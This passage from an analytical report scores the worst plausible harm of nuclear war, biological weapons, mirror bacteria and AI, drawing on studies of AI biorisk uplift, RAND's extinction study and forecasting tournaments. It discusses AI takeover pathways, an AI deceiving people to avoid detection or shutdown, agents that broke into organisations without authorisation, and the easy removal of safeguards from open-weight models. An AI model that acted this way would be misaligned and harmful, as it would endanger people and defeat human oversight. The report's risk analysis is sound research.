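The largest war would probably reach T whether Rutgers or Los Alamos is right. If only a tenth of the assumed soot reached the stratosphere, there would still be 15 million tonnes of it, nearly as much as in the second row of the table, where 926 million people have no food. For the war to fall short of T, the assumed amount would have to be too high by much more than a factor of ten, and Los Alamos's result would have to hold for a war many times larger than the one it modelled.

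Even a war that produced no soot might come close to T. By the Rutgers group's figures, a halt to international food trade would leave 5.2% of people without enough to eat if harvests and the use of animal feed stayed normal. The explosions in the largest war kill 5.4%, which brings the total to 10.6%, just over T. That total counts some people twice and depends on a complete and lasting end to trade, so 8.6 remains the better lower score, though not by much.

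### Biological attacks and official estimates

Biological attacks have killed far fewer people than their reputation suggests. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a review that listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which together caused one death, and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only one of the 42 to kill anyone was the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five. Attacks by states were deadlier, and histories covering 1915 to 2000 record 18 uses or possible uses in war. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused 330 casualties on average, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Scaled to today's population, that outbreak gives biological weapons a realised harm of 5.0.

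Official estimates of what an attack could do are far higher. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, published *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. According to Wilson's *Biological Terrorism*, the report projected 130,000 to 3 million deaths from an attack on Washington, which Wilson likens to the toll of a hydrogen bomb. The upper figure is 600,000 times the toll of the 2001 letters. A Justice Department exercise that imagined an attack on Denver arrived at 950 or more deaths within a week. Official estimates for a single American city therefore differ by a factor of about 3,000, depending on the attack that officials imagine.

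The estimates assume an attacker for whom everything goes right, and hardly anyone has managed that in a century of trying. This record is strong evidence that a mass-casualty attack is unlikely, but weaker evidence about the maximum harm one could do. Several states kept large biological weapons programmes but seldom used the weapons, a treaty has banned them since the 1970s, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie judge that terrorists have so far lacked the capability. If nobody competent has used a weapon, its record will be mild however much harm it could do. The upper estimate for Washington, scaled from the 1993 population, scores 6.6.

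An attack on one city can kill at most the city's population, but a contagious disease can spread further. A government-commissioned assessment cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a pandemic from an escaped laboratory influenza virus would kill 4 to 80 million people. Other researchers have suggested that a modified virus could kill up to a billion, which scores 9.0. Natural diseases show that tolls on this scale are possible. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, and by some estimates the sixth-century plague killed over 10% of the world's population, which would put it past T. Several Native American peoples lost between 86% and 98% of their population after European diseases arrived.

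These precedents have limits too. The Native American peoples had no immunity and often faced several diseases at once. To kill nearly everyone, a disease would have to reach remote communities, kill people with rare inherited resistance and spread despite every countermeasure. Evolution may also make this less likely, because a germ that kills its hosts quickly tends to spread less. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that all of this makes extinction improbable but deny that it rules extinction out, particularly once people can design a disease deliberately.

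### Extending the line from past attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tried to estimate the chance of a vast biological attack from the record of small ones. Earlier researchers had found that the severity of terrorist attacks follows a power law, the kind of curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics. For biological and chemical terrorism, the chance that the toll X of an attack exceeds x is roughly:

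P(X > x) = x^(−0.5)

An attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely, so one that kills more than 1,000 people is about a thirtieth as likely as one that kills a single person. By the same rule, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of attacks on that scale end in extinction, perhaps because society collapses, the annual risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million.

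They repeated the exercise for wars, using data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 and an exponent of 0.41. On that basis, about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, a tenth of wars that large kill by biological means, and a tenth of those end in extinction, the annual risk of extinction from biological warfare is about 5 in 10 million.

The calculation is simple, but its result depends almost entirely on whether the line continues beyond the data. The large attack used as an example, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, caused somewhat over 1,000 casualties, mostly injuries. From there the line has to stay straight for more than six further powers of ten, with no data to check it against. The effect of a small error in its slope grows with that distance. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 makes an attack that kills 5 billion people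 about nine times less likely, and lowering it to 0.4 makes it about nine times more likely.

The method also assumes that the same process produces small and enormous attacks, although a person who poisons a few neighbours and a state that releases a pandemic have little in common except that researchers put them in the same category. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the method's main fault is assuming that the future will resemble the past, because cheaper and more capable biotechnology could make terrible attacks much more likely. They call the model naive and offer its results only as rough orders of magnitude.

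A more basic problem with using a power law to score maximum harm is that it has no upper limit. The same formula gives about a 1 in 280,000 chance that an attack kills 80 billion people, ten times the number alive today. For the same reason, Cirillo and Taleb had to add the world's population as an upper bound to their epidemic data. A coder can therefore use the extrapolation to estimate how likely a given death toll is, but not whether it is possible. The extrapolation is still a good reason not to treat 30,000 deaths as a natural limit.

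### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists raised the maximum plausible harm from biology by describing a new risk, though no attack or accident had occurred. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) considers bacteria made entirely of mirror-image versions of the molecules found in all known life. No such bacteria exist. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and go on infecting people from the environment. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they gave no death toll.

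They stressed that their analysis was uncertain. Experiments support part of it, since individual mirror-image proteins do not reliably provoke important immune responses, but nobody can test the whole argument without making a mirror-image organism. Nuclear winter has more direct evidence behind it, because the weapons exist, cities have burned, and instruments have tracked smoke from forest fires in the stratosphere.

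The warning is more credible because most of its authors began as sceptics, and because researchers seldom gain from declaring their own goal too dangerous to pursue. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* notes that Adamala had herself worked toward mirror cells.

Two of the authors described the response to their warning in Think Global Health in 2025. After a meeting at Asilomar in California that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risk. The two authors knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal. They announced conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the National Academies had begun an independent investigation. This is the authors' own account, and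 people could sign such a statement without checking the immunology, as long as they believed the danger was plausible. Their signatures would be weak evidence for a probability estimate, but a ceiling on harm only requires the danger to be plausible.

Mirror bacteria now have to be included in the score as a disputed step, because the definition covers what could plausibly exist within ten years. Adamala and colleagues put the capability at least a decade away, two authors in Think Global Health gave 10 to 30 years, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50. A coder working in December 2024 could have left mirror bacteria out, but one working in October 2026 has to look ahead to October 2036, which is past the earliest of those dates. Deliberate use also counts. The two authors find it hard to imagine anyone wanting a weapon that would kill so indiscriminately,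 but they do not rule out an extremist group that would.

### A score and range for each anchor

Biological weapons score 6.6 when scenarios that depend on disputed steps are excluded, based on the official estimate for an attack on one city. Including disputed steps raises the score to 9.0, for a pandemic that kills a billion people. Mirror bacteria raise it to as much as 9.9, which represents the death of everyone alive. This is the only available upper limit because nobody has published a death toll for them.

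| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | 5.5 to 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Ceiling without disputed steps | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Ceiling with disputed steps | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Single score, if a calculation needs one | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The single scores are midpoints of the ranges and mean little on their own. The biological midpoint, for example, corresponds to nearly 200 million deaths because that is halfway between two very different events.

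The two ranges also rest on different kinds of evidence. The lower nuclear score comes from measured explosions, and the upper one adds a climate model with a disputed step that researchers can study. Better data on how cities burn would narrow the range. The upper biological score comes from extrapolating a trend far beyond the data, or from reasoning about an organism that nobody has made. The evidence on AI is similar, since the recorded harm is also mild so far and the worst outcomes also depend on arguments about systems that do not yet exist. A coder who accepts 9.9 for biological weapons on such evidence cannot reject a high score for AI merely because it rests on argument. She should still require more of an argument about AI than that it is frightening, because the case that mirror bacteria are dangerous persuaded specialists who had expected to disagree with it.

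A wider range of scores produces a wider range of similarity weights. If a new technology scores 9.9 and the weights depend only on the ceiling and follow the e^(−d) rule, the nuclear case gets a weight of 0.27 or 0.90, depending on which end of its range the coder uses, about a threefold difference. The biological case can get a weight anywhere from 0.04 to 1, a 27-fold difference. Entering only the midpoints would hide most of this variation, so a forecaster should run the calculation at both ends of each range.

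## Scoring AI from its record, its access to other weapons and its own agency

A coder can estimate AI's maximum plausible harm from the harm it has already done, the weapons it could help someone obtain, what a system with its own goal could do, or the limits people place on it. These approaches give answers ranging from one death to human extinction.

### What AI has done so far

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, 2026). Nobody had authorised the agents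 to enter any of these systems. Neither company reported any deaths.

Incidents like these, which killed no one, have no score because zero has no logarithm. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and that one death gives AI a score of 0. A coder who also counted deaths in wars where armies used AI to help choose targets would give a higher score, but nobody has a reliable count of how many of those people would have lived without it.

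The harm a technology has already caused sets only a lower bound on its maximum plausible harm. On 5 August 1945 no nuclear explosion had killed anyone, and a coder who took that record as the limit would have been wrong by five orders of magnitude within a week. But physicists had already tested a bomb in the desert and could calculate its energy, whereas nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. A mild record is therefore compatible with a high maximum for AI, but the history of the bomb isn't enough to establish one.

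The 2026 incidents are more useful as evidence for one step in a longer pathway, in which an AI system gains access to computers that nobody gave it. The record of later steps is empty. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, bought the materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous agent or released a pathogen. (Projecting the trend in AI incidents forward is a way to estimate how likely a given harm is, which is a separate matter from the maximum.)

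### The ceiling AI could inherit from a pathogen

If AI enabled someone to make a pathogen they could not have made without it, AI could do at least as much harm as the pathogen. The pathogen's harm is then AI's inherited ceiling. Biological weapons score 6.6 for an attack on one city, 9.0 for a pandemic from a modified virus and as much as 9.9 for mirror bacteria, so AI would get one of these scores too. This holds even if the AI has neither superhuman intelligence nor aims of its own.

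Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns that powerful AI could give malicious but otherwise average people an easy way to kill millions, and could let people who already have the expertise do more damage than they can now. Only the help to experts would raise the maximum harm above what biological weapons can already cause. When more people can make an existing weapon, an attack becomes more likely, but the worst attack is no worse than what an expert could already carry out.

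Most experiments so far have tested novices. They are therefore mainly informative about probability, and about whether AI's help makes any difference at all.

AI seems to make a large difference on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives figures for the same kind of test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, scored 55% to 61%. Novices who used LLMs scored 28%, better than the experts but about half of what the best models scored alone.

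The novices' figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs substantially helped beginners with biology tasks on a computer. The groups were small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests over two months, and 47 people with a science background and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one task each.

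### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

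The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

Too few people finished for the trial to show that the LLMs were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, the completion rate was higher in the LLM group. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others.

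The trial also left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately, without joining them into one project. But beginners with four hours of training in using an LLM may get much less out of it than practised users would. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for worst-case estimates, such as a ceiling on harm.

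The reason the LLMs helped so little matters for the next ten years. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people get from practice and that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' transcripts and found that the LLMs had often given incorrect advice. In their comparison, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a model from 2026 got both right. Developers can correct bad advice in the next model, but a novice may need months of lab practice to develop manual skill. To the extent that bad advice was the obstacle, the trial's result is already out of date.

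Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. In September 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for known weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic was judging its own product, and companies tend to be cautious in such judgements. In 2025, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safety measures because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training.

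The distinction between known and novel weapons matches a gap in the biological scores. A known agent supports a score of 6.6, or 7.9 if it is a laboratory influenza virus whose escape could kill 80 million people. Scores of 9.0 and above all require a novel one. There is some evidence that AI can help design such an agent. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI composed complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses. These viruses infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*, but RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that such viruses do not infect people. A human pathogen would have to get past an immune system and spread from person to person, so the step from these designs to a new pandemic remains disputed.

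### Why low odds don't lower the ceiling

Olvera makes the sceptical case in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. An attacker must obtain the starting material, assemble the DNA, grow the organism, keep it stable, test it and deploy it. If there are seven such steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. An LLM that helps with a few steps doesn't make the others any easier.

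If AI made three of the seven steps certain, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 6.3%. That is still low, as Olvera argues, but the eightfold increase would matter a great deal if many people tried. The argument concerns probability. A chain of difficult steps would lower the maximum plausible harm only if no one could complete at least one of them even with AI's help, and for known agents, several states completed all of them in the last century without AI.

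A coder also can't count on developers to keep this help out of reach. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biology there, says her team tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found them about as capable as the leading commercial models. The team also found that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was cheap and fairly easy. Guerra stresses that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long pathway, and Olvera largely agrees. The inherited ceiling still holds under both accounts, because it requires only one plausible case in which AI's help is decisive.

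### Whether to charge the deaths to AI or to the pathogen

If AI helps someone start a pandemic, every death depends on both the AI and the pathogen, so under the test in the scoring definition, all the deaths count towards both ceilings. This isn't an error in itself, because the ceilings are not shares of a total. But a forecaster would be double counting if they added the two ceilings together, or entered the same imagined pandemic once as a biological catastrophe and again as an AI catastrophe.

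A more serious difficulty is that many other technologies could inherit a ceiling in this way. Five people in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the core tasks with only the internet, so the internet arguably deserves the same score. So do DNA synthesis, the refrigerator and mains electricity, which every modern laboratory needs. If they all score 9.0, the ceiling no longer distinguishes dangerous technologies from harmless ones, which was the reason for scoring it.

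A coder can record inherited harm, meaning what people might do with AI's help, in a separate column from the harm that an AI system might pursue or set off itself. This works better than excluding the weaker cases by asking whether the attacker could have used a substitute. That test would not exclude electricity, although it would exclude AI in any case where a textbook would have been enough.

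The right column depends on the purpose. A government deciding whether to restrict AI should include inherited harm, since a restriction might prevent it. A forecaster measuring how much AI resembles biological weapons should exclude it. If AI inherits the biological score, the distance between the two is zero and the similarity weight is 1, regardless of AI's own properties.

### The argument from agency

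Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry about people losing control of AI as well as about people using it as a weapon. It covers public warnings by Anthropic researchers that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Loss of control would add a system that keeps pursuing an objective when people would stop, which is not included in either AI's record or the ceiling it inherits from other weapons.

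Ordinary disasters tend to stop. An epidemic slows when people stay away from each other, and a war ends when one side surrenders or can no longer fight. An industrial accident has no aim, so nothing goes on to target the survivors. A capable AI system whose objective required removing people could observe how they responded, change its method and combine several methods. The case for a very high score depends more on this ability to persist and combine methods than on any one weapon.

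*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) tests the extreme version of the argument, that AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics and hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count a global catastrophe that left survivors. They examined three routes to extinction.

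**Nuclear war.** The team assumed an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely still leave survivors. People live too far apart for the warheads to hit everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

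**Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill close to 100% of those infected, and that AI could spread it worldwide quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to find and kill by other means. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

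**Climate.** A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, because they trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's conclusion that the gases are a true extinction threat and might falsify the team's hypothesis, though the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

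The team also concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and that its attempt would fail without any one of them:

- an objective that includes human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are gone

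Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. There is more evidence for some of them than for others. In the 2026 break-ins, agents gained unauthorised access to computers, which falls short of control over a chemical plant. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception. In a separate paper, RAND warns that combining highly capable AI with mobile, dexterous robots could create serious vulnerabilities. Such robots would also help with the last capability. The team pointed out that, for now, the infrastructure AI runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

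### What RAND's verdicts do to the score

RAND's question set a higher bar than the one a coder has to answer. The RAND team's answer depended on whether the last isolated communities would survive, which hardly changes a score in powers of ten.

RAND ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction, yet a nuclear war between the largest powers scores 8.6 from the explosions alone and 9.8 with the disputed soot. AI would get the same scores if it could plausibly start such a war. RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use: a government makes AI part of the decision chain, an AI deceives the people in charge with false messages or manipulated data, or an AI gains control of the systems without permission. A coder who finds any of these plausible can agree with RAND's verdict on extinction and still put AI at or near the catastrophe threshold T.

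The climate route could end in extinction, but the definition counts only deaths within ten years of the first event. The planet might take longer than that to become uninhabitable, so many of the deaths might not count toward the score.

RAND's team treated combined methods as a complication, but gave a strong example of their effect, in which a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. They also observed that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Studying each weapon separately tends to understate what an adversary could do with all of them.

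Critics of the study also object that a very capable AI wouldn't have to limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones among the possible misuses of advanced AI. The late discovery of nuclear winter partly supports this objection, but nobody can score an unknown weapon, because nobody can write out a pathway for it.

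Their more important reply is that an AI would have more time if it first took control of governments, or of the systems they depend on. RAND's AI has to hide its plan until it is too late for people to respond, and then survive the collapse it caused. An AI already in control would not have to do either. It could keep people alive to run its power stations for as long as it needed them, and take decades or centuries to carry out its plans. On this view the hard part is gaining control, which may require very little killing. In May 1940 German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with nearly nine million inhabitants, surrendered within a day.

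The Dutch example also weakens the case in two ways. Germany had an army in the country to enforce the surrender, and other armies drove it out five years later. An AI would need some equivalent of the soldiers, which brings back RAND's point about control of physical systems. It would also have to hold power for far longer than five years. Still, the reply removes the deadline, and with it much of the reason to think that isolated survivors would save the species.

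Under the scoring definition, this reply mainly affects the separate mark for lasting loss of human control, because deaths that an AI in control might cause a century later fall outside the ten-year window. A coder who finds the reply plausible should mark loss of control as "yes", but should raise the death score only if she can describe how people would die during the takeover or its first ten years.

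### The sceptical cap

In "AI as Normal Technology", written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think most discussion of AI's dangers confuses capability, which is what a system can do in principle, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They accept that AI's capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But a capable system does large-scale harm only if it also has power, and they believe people can control how much power it gets.

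They argue that people hand over power gradually and take it back after failures. If someone sends a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Companies that skip this process tend to suffer. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, while the more careful Waymo leads the industry.

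For deliberate misuse, they rely on defences outside the model. An AI drafting a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Spam filters and secure browsers stop the fraud at the recipient's end. For biological weapons, they would put the main defences at the point where an attacker has to obtain materials. Governments are building some of these. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists an article on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, and Britain is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab. RAND's Guerra is more worried about the threat but recommends much the same approach, with barriers at every stage from information and materials to detection and response.

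Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a maximum death toll, but for accidents they consider nuclear power a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because the harm falls mainly where the failure occurs. In the old dispute over reactors, the official worst case scores 3.5 and the public's fears score 5.0. A coder who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account could put AI in the same range.

The strongest reply is that AI systems may take power that nobody gave them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations in 2026 had not been granted that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these agents reached only computers, not laboratories or missiles, and that the companies found out. That is a fair answer about how much harm to expect, but the ceiling concerns the worst plausible case, and a limit that depends on people always controlling access is weaker once agents have got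 around those controls.

Defences also reduce the maximum plausible harm less than they reduce the probability of an attack. DNA screening makes an attack less likely, but an attacker needs only one supplier that fails to check. A defence lowers the maximum only if it would still work in the worst plausible case. Having enough vaccine for everyone before an outbreak might do that for a known virus.

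Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is reasonable in an essay about the economy and everyday life, but an estimate of AI's maximum plausible harm has to include deliberate use in war. A government that put AI into its nuclear chain of command would be giving it power on purpose, and their argument about cautious adoption would need further work to apply. They also concede that a single company's AI agent might cause catastrophic data loss if it controlled almost every consumer device, which they see as a reason to prevent such concentration.

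Their strongest argument against a high score is that catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions on a vast scale, is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. A coder scoring the asteroid before those measurements would have had to include an impact, and could have removed it afterward. Likewise, AI's higher score should be dropped if research shows that a disputed step is impossible.

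### The scores side by side

AI scores 3.5 without the disputed steps and 9.9 with them. The 3.5 comes from nuclear reactors, so it is only as reliable as the comparison between AI and reactors. A coder who accepts that AI could help someone make a known biological weapon but doubts anything beyond that should raise the lower score to 6.6. The mark for loss of control is "yes" only if the disputed steps are included. The single scores in the table are again midpoints, and averaging them across the rows would give a figure that nobody in the dispute believes.

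| Basis for the score | Range | Single score | What a coder has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0 | 0 | That one death is the worst single event so far; this is a floor |
| Inherited ceiling | 6.6 to 9.9 | 8.3 | That AI's help makes the difference for at least one attacker; above 7.9, that the weapon is new |
| Agency | 8.6 to 9.9 | 9.3 | That an AI could gain control of nuclear weapons or pathogens and would use them |
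| Sceptical cap | 3.5 to 5.0 | 4.3 | That people keep control of what AI can affect, and that their defences hold even in the worst plausible case |

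## Using expert ratings of AI against nuclear war and pandemics

The scores for AI run from 0 to 9.9, and a coder who can't settle the disputed steps herself may want to see what experts think. If a survey compares AI with an anchor such as nuclear war, everyone who answers that AI could be at least as bad has in effect given it the nuclear score or higher. If a survey asks how likely particular death tolls are, she can choose a minimum probability and use the largest toll that experts consider at least that likely. The first method depends heavily on how the question is worded, and the second brings probability back into a score that is supposed to leave it out.

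### A direct comparison with nuclear war

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who publish on natural language processing (NLP), the field behind chatbots, in May and June 2022. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed, fully or weakly, that it is "plausible" that the decisions of AI systems "could" lead, before the century ends, to a disaster no less severe than "all-out nuclear war". Respondents could decline to take a side, but there was no neutral option. The results cover 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified.

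The statement has two hedges, "plausible" and "could". Read strictly, a person who agrees with it commits to very little, since even a one-in-a-million chance might be enough. Michael and colleagues read more into it, and take the 36% as a sign of concern that may warrant deeper discussion in the field. The answers don't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-three chance. That is a serious fault in a measure of risk, but not in a measure of maximum plausible harm, which includes unlikely outcomes. However, a coder can't tell which reading each person used. Someone who disagreed may have meant that such a catastrophe is impossible, or only that it is too unlikely to worry about.

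Some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. They seemed to put AI's worst case below nuclear war. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the data, the design and the use. These respondents could have expected a catastrophe and still disagreed with the statement, because they would blame people for it. The statement also doesn't clearly cover a person using AI to make a pathogen, so it is better evidence about AI's own agency than about its inherited ceiling.

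### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and asked 169 participants for probabilities. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other relevant subjects. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good ones. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's answers and scored those predictions. After four months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other to change its forecasts much.

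The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which matches the threshold T except for the shorter window, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. They kept the questions on pathogens out of the team discussions because, as Bridget Williams explains, they worried that participants might generate dangerous information. They put those questions in separate surveys, and 73 superforecasters and 7 biorisk experts completed the final one.

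The table gives median probabilities by 2100. The AI and pathogen figures come from a summary by Rose Hadshar, and the nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe.

| Risk | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
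| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

The biorisk experts' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 1%. Their ratio would be as low as the superforecasters' 1.3% only if they had given a catastrophe a probability of about 80%, so it was almost certainly much higher. A more exact figure would mean little with only seven experts.

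### What the ratio measures

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, yet they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The ratio accounts for the reversal. Unless extinction comes too slowly to fit the five-year window, it is also a catastrophe, so:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe)

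The ratio is the last term, the chance that an event that kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill almost everyone. If a forecaster decides that nuclear war is twice as likely as she had thought, but no more deadly, both her probabilities double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio therefore shows how severe she thinks the worst events would be, separately from how often she expects them. The Forecasting Research Institute reasons similarly about its nuclear results. The two groups differed by only a factor of two on catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven on extinction, which could mean they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

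By this measure, even the superforecasters, who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe at all, thought an AI catastrophe was almost ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. This may be because, as the teams argued in writing, a nuclear war would mostly hit the northern hemisphere and would probably spare remote islands, whereas an AI might act against people to avoid being shut down, or use up resources they need to live. Some forecasters replied that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places.

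The superforecasters' rows are the fairest to compare, because largely the same people answered about every risk. Different experts answered about each risk, about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons, so a gap between their rows may reflect differences between the groups of experts as much as differences between the risks.

A ratio of two medians can also misrepresent what individual forecasters think. Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction probabilities of 0.5%, 0.1% and 10%, respectively. Two of them think half of all catastrophes would end in extinction, but the ratio of the medians, 0.5% to 10%, is only 5%. A coder with access to the individual answers should calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median.

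### Why the ratio is not a ceiling

The ratio measures the probability of extinction rather than the number of deaths. A nuclear war that killed 6.4 billion people would score 9.8 but add nothing to the chance of extinction, because 1.6 billion people would survive. A technology could therefore score very high on maximum plausible harm and still have a ratio of zero.

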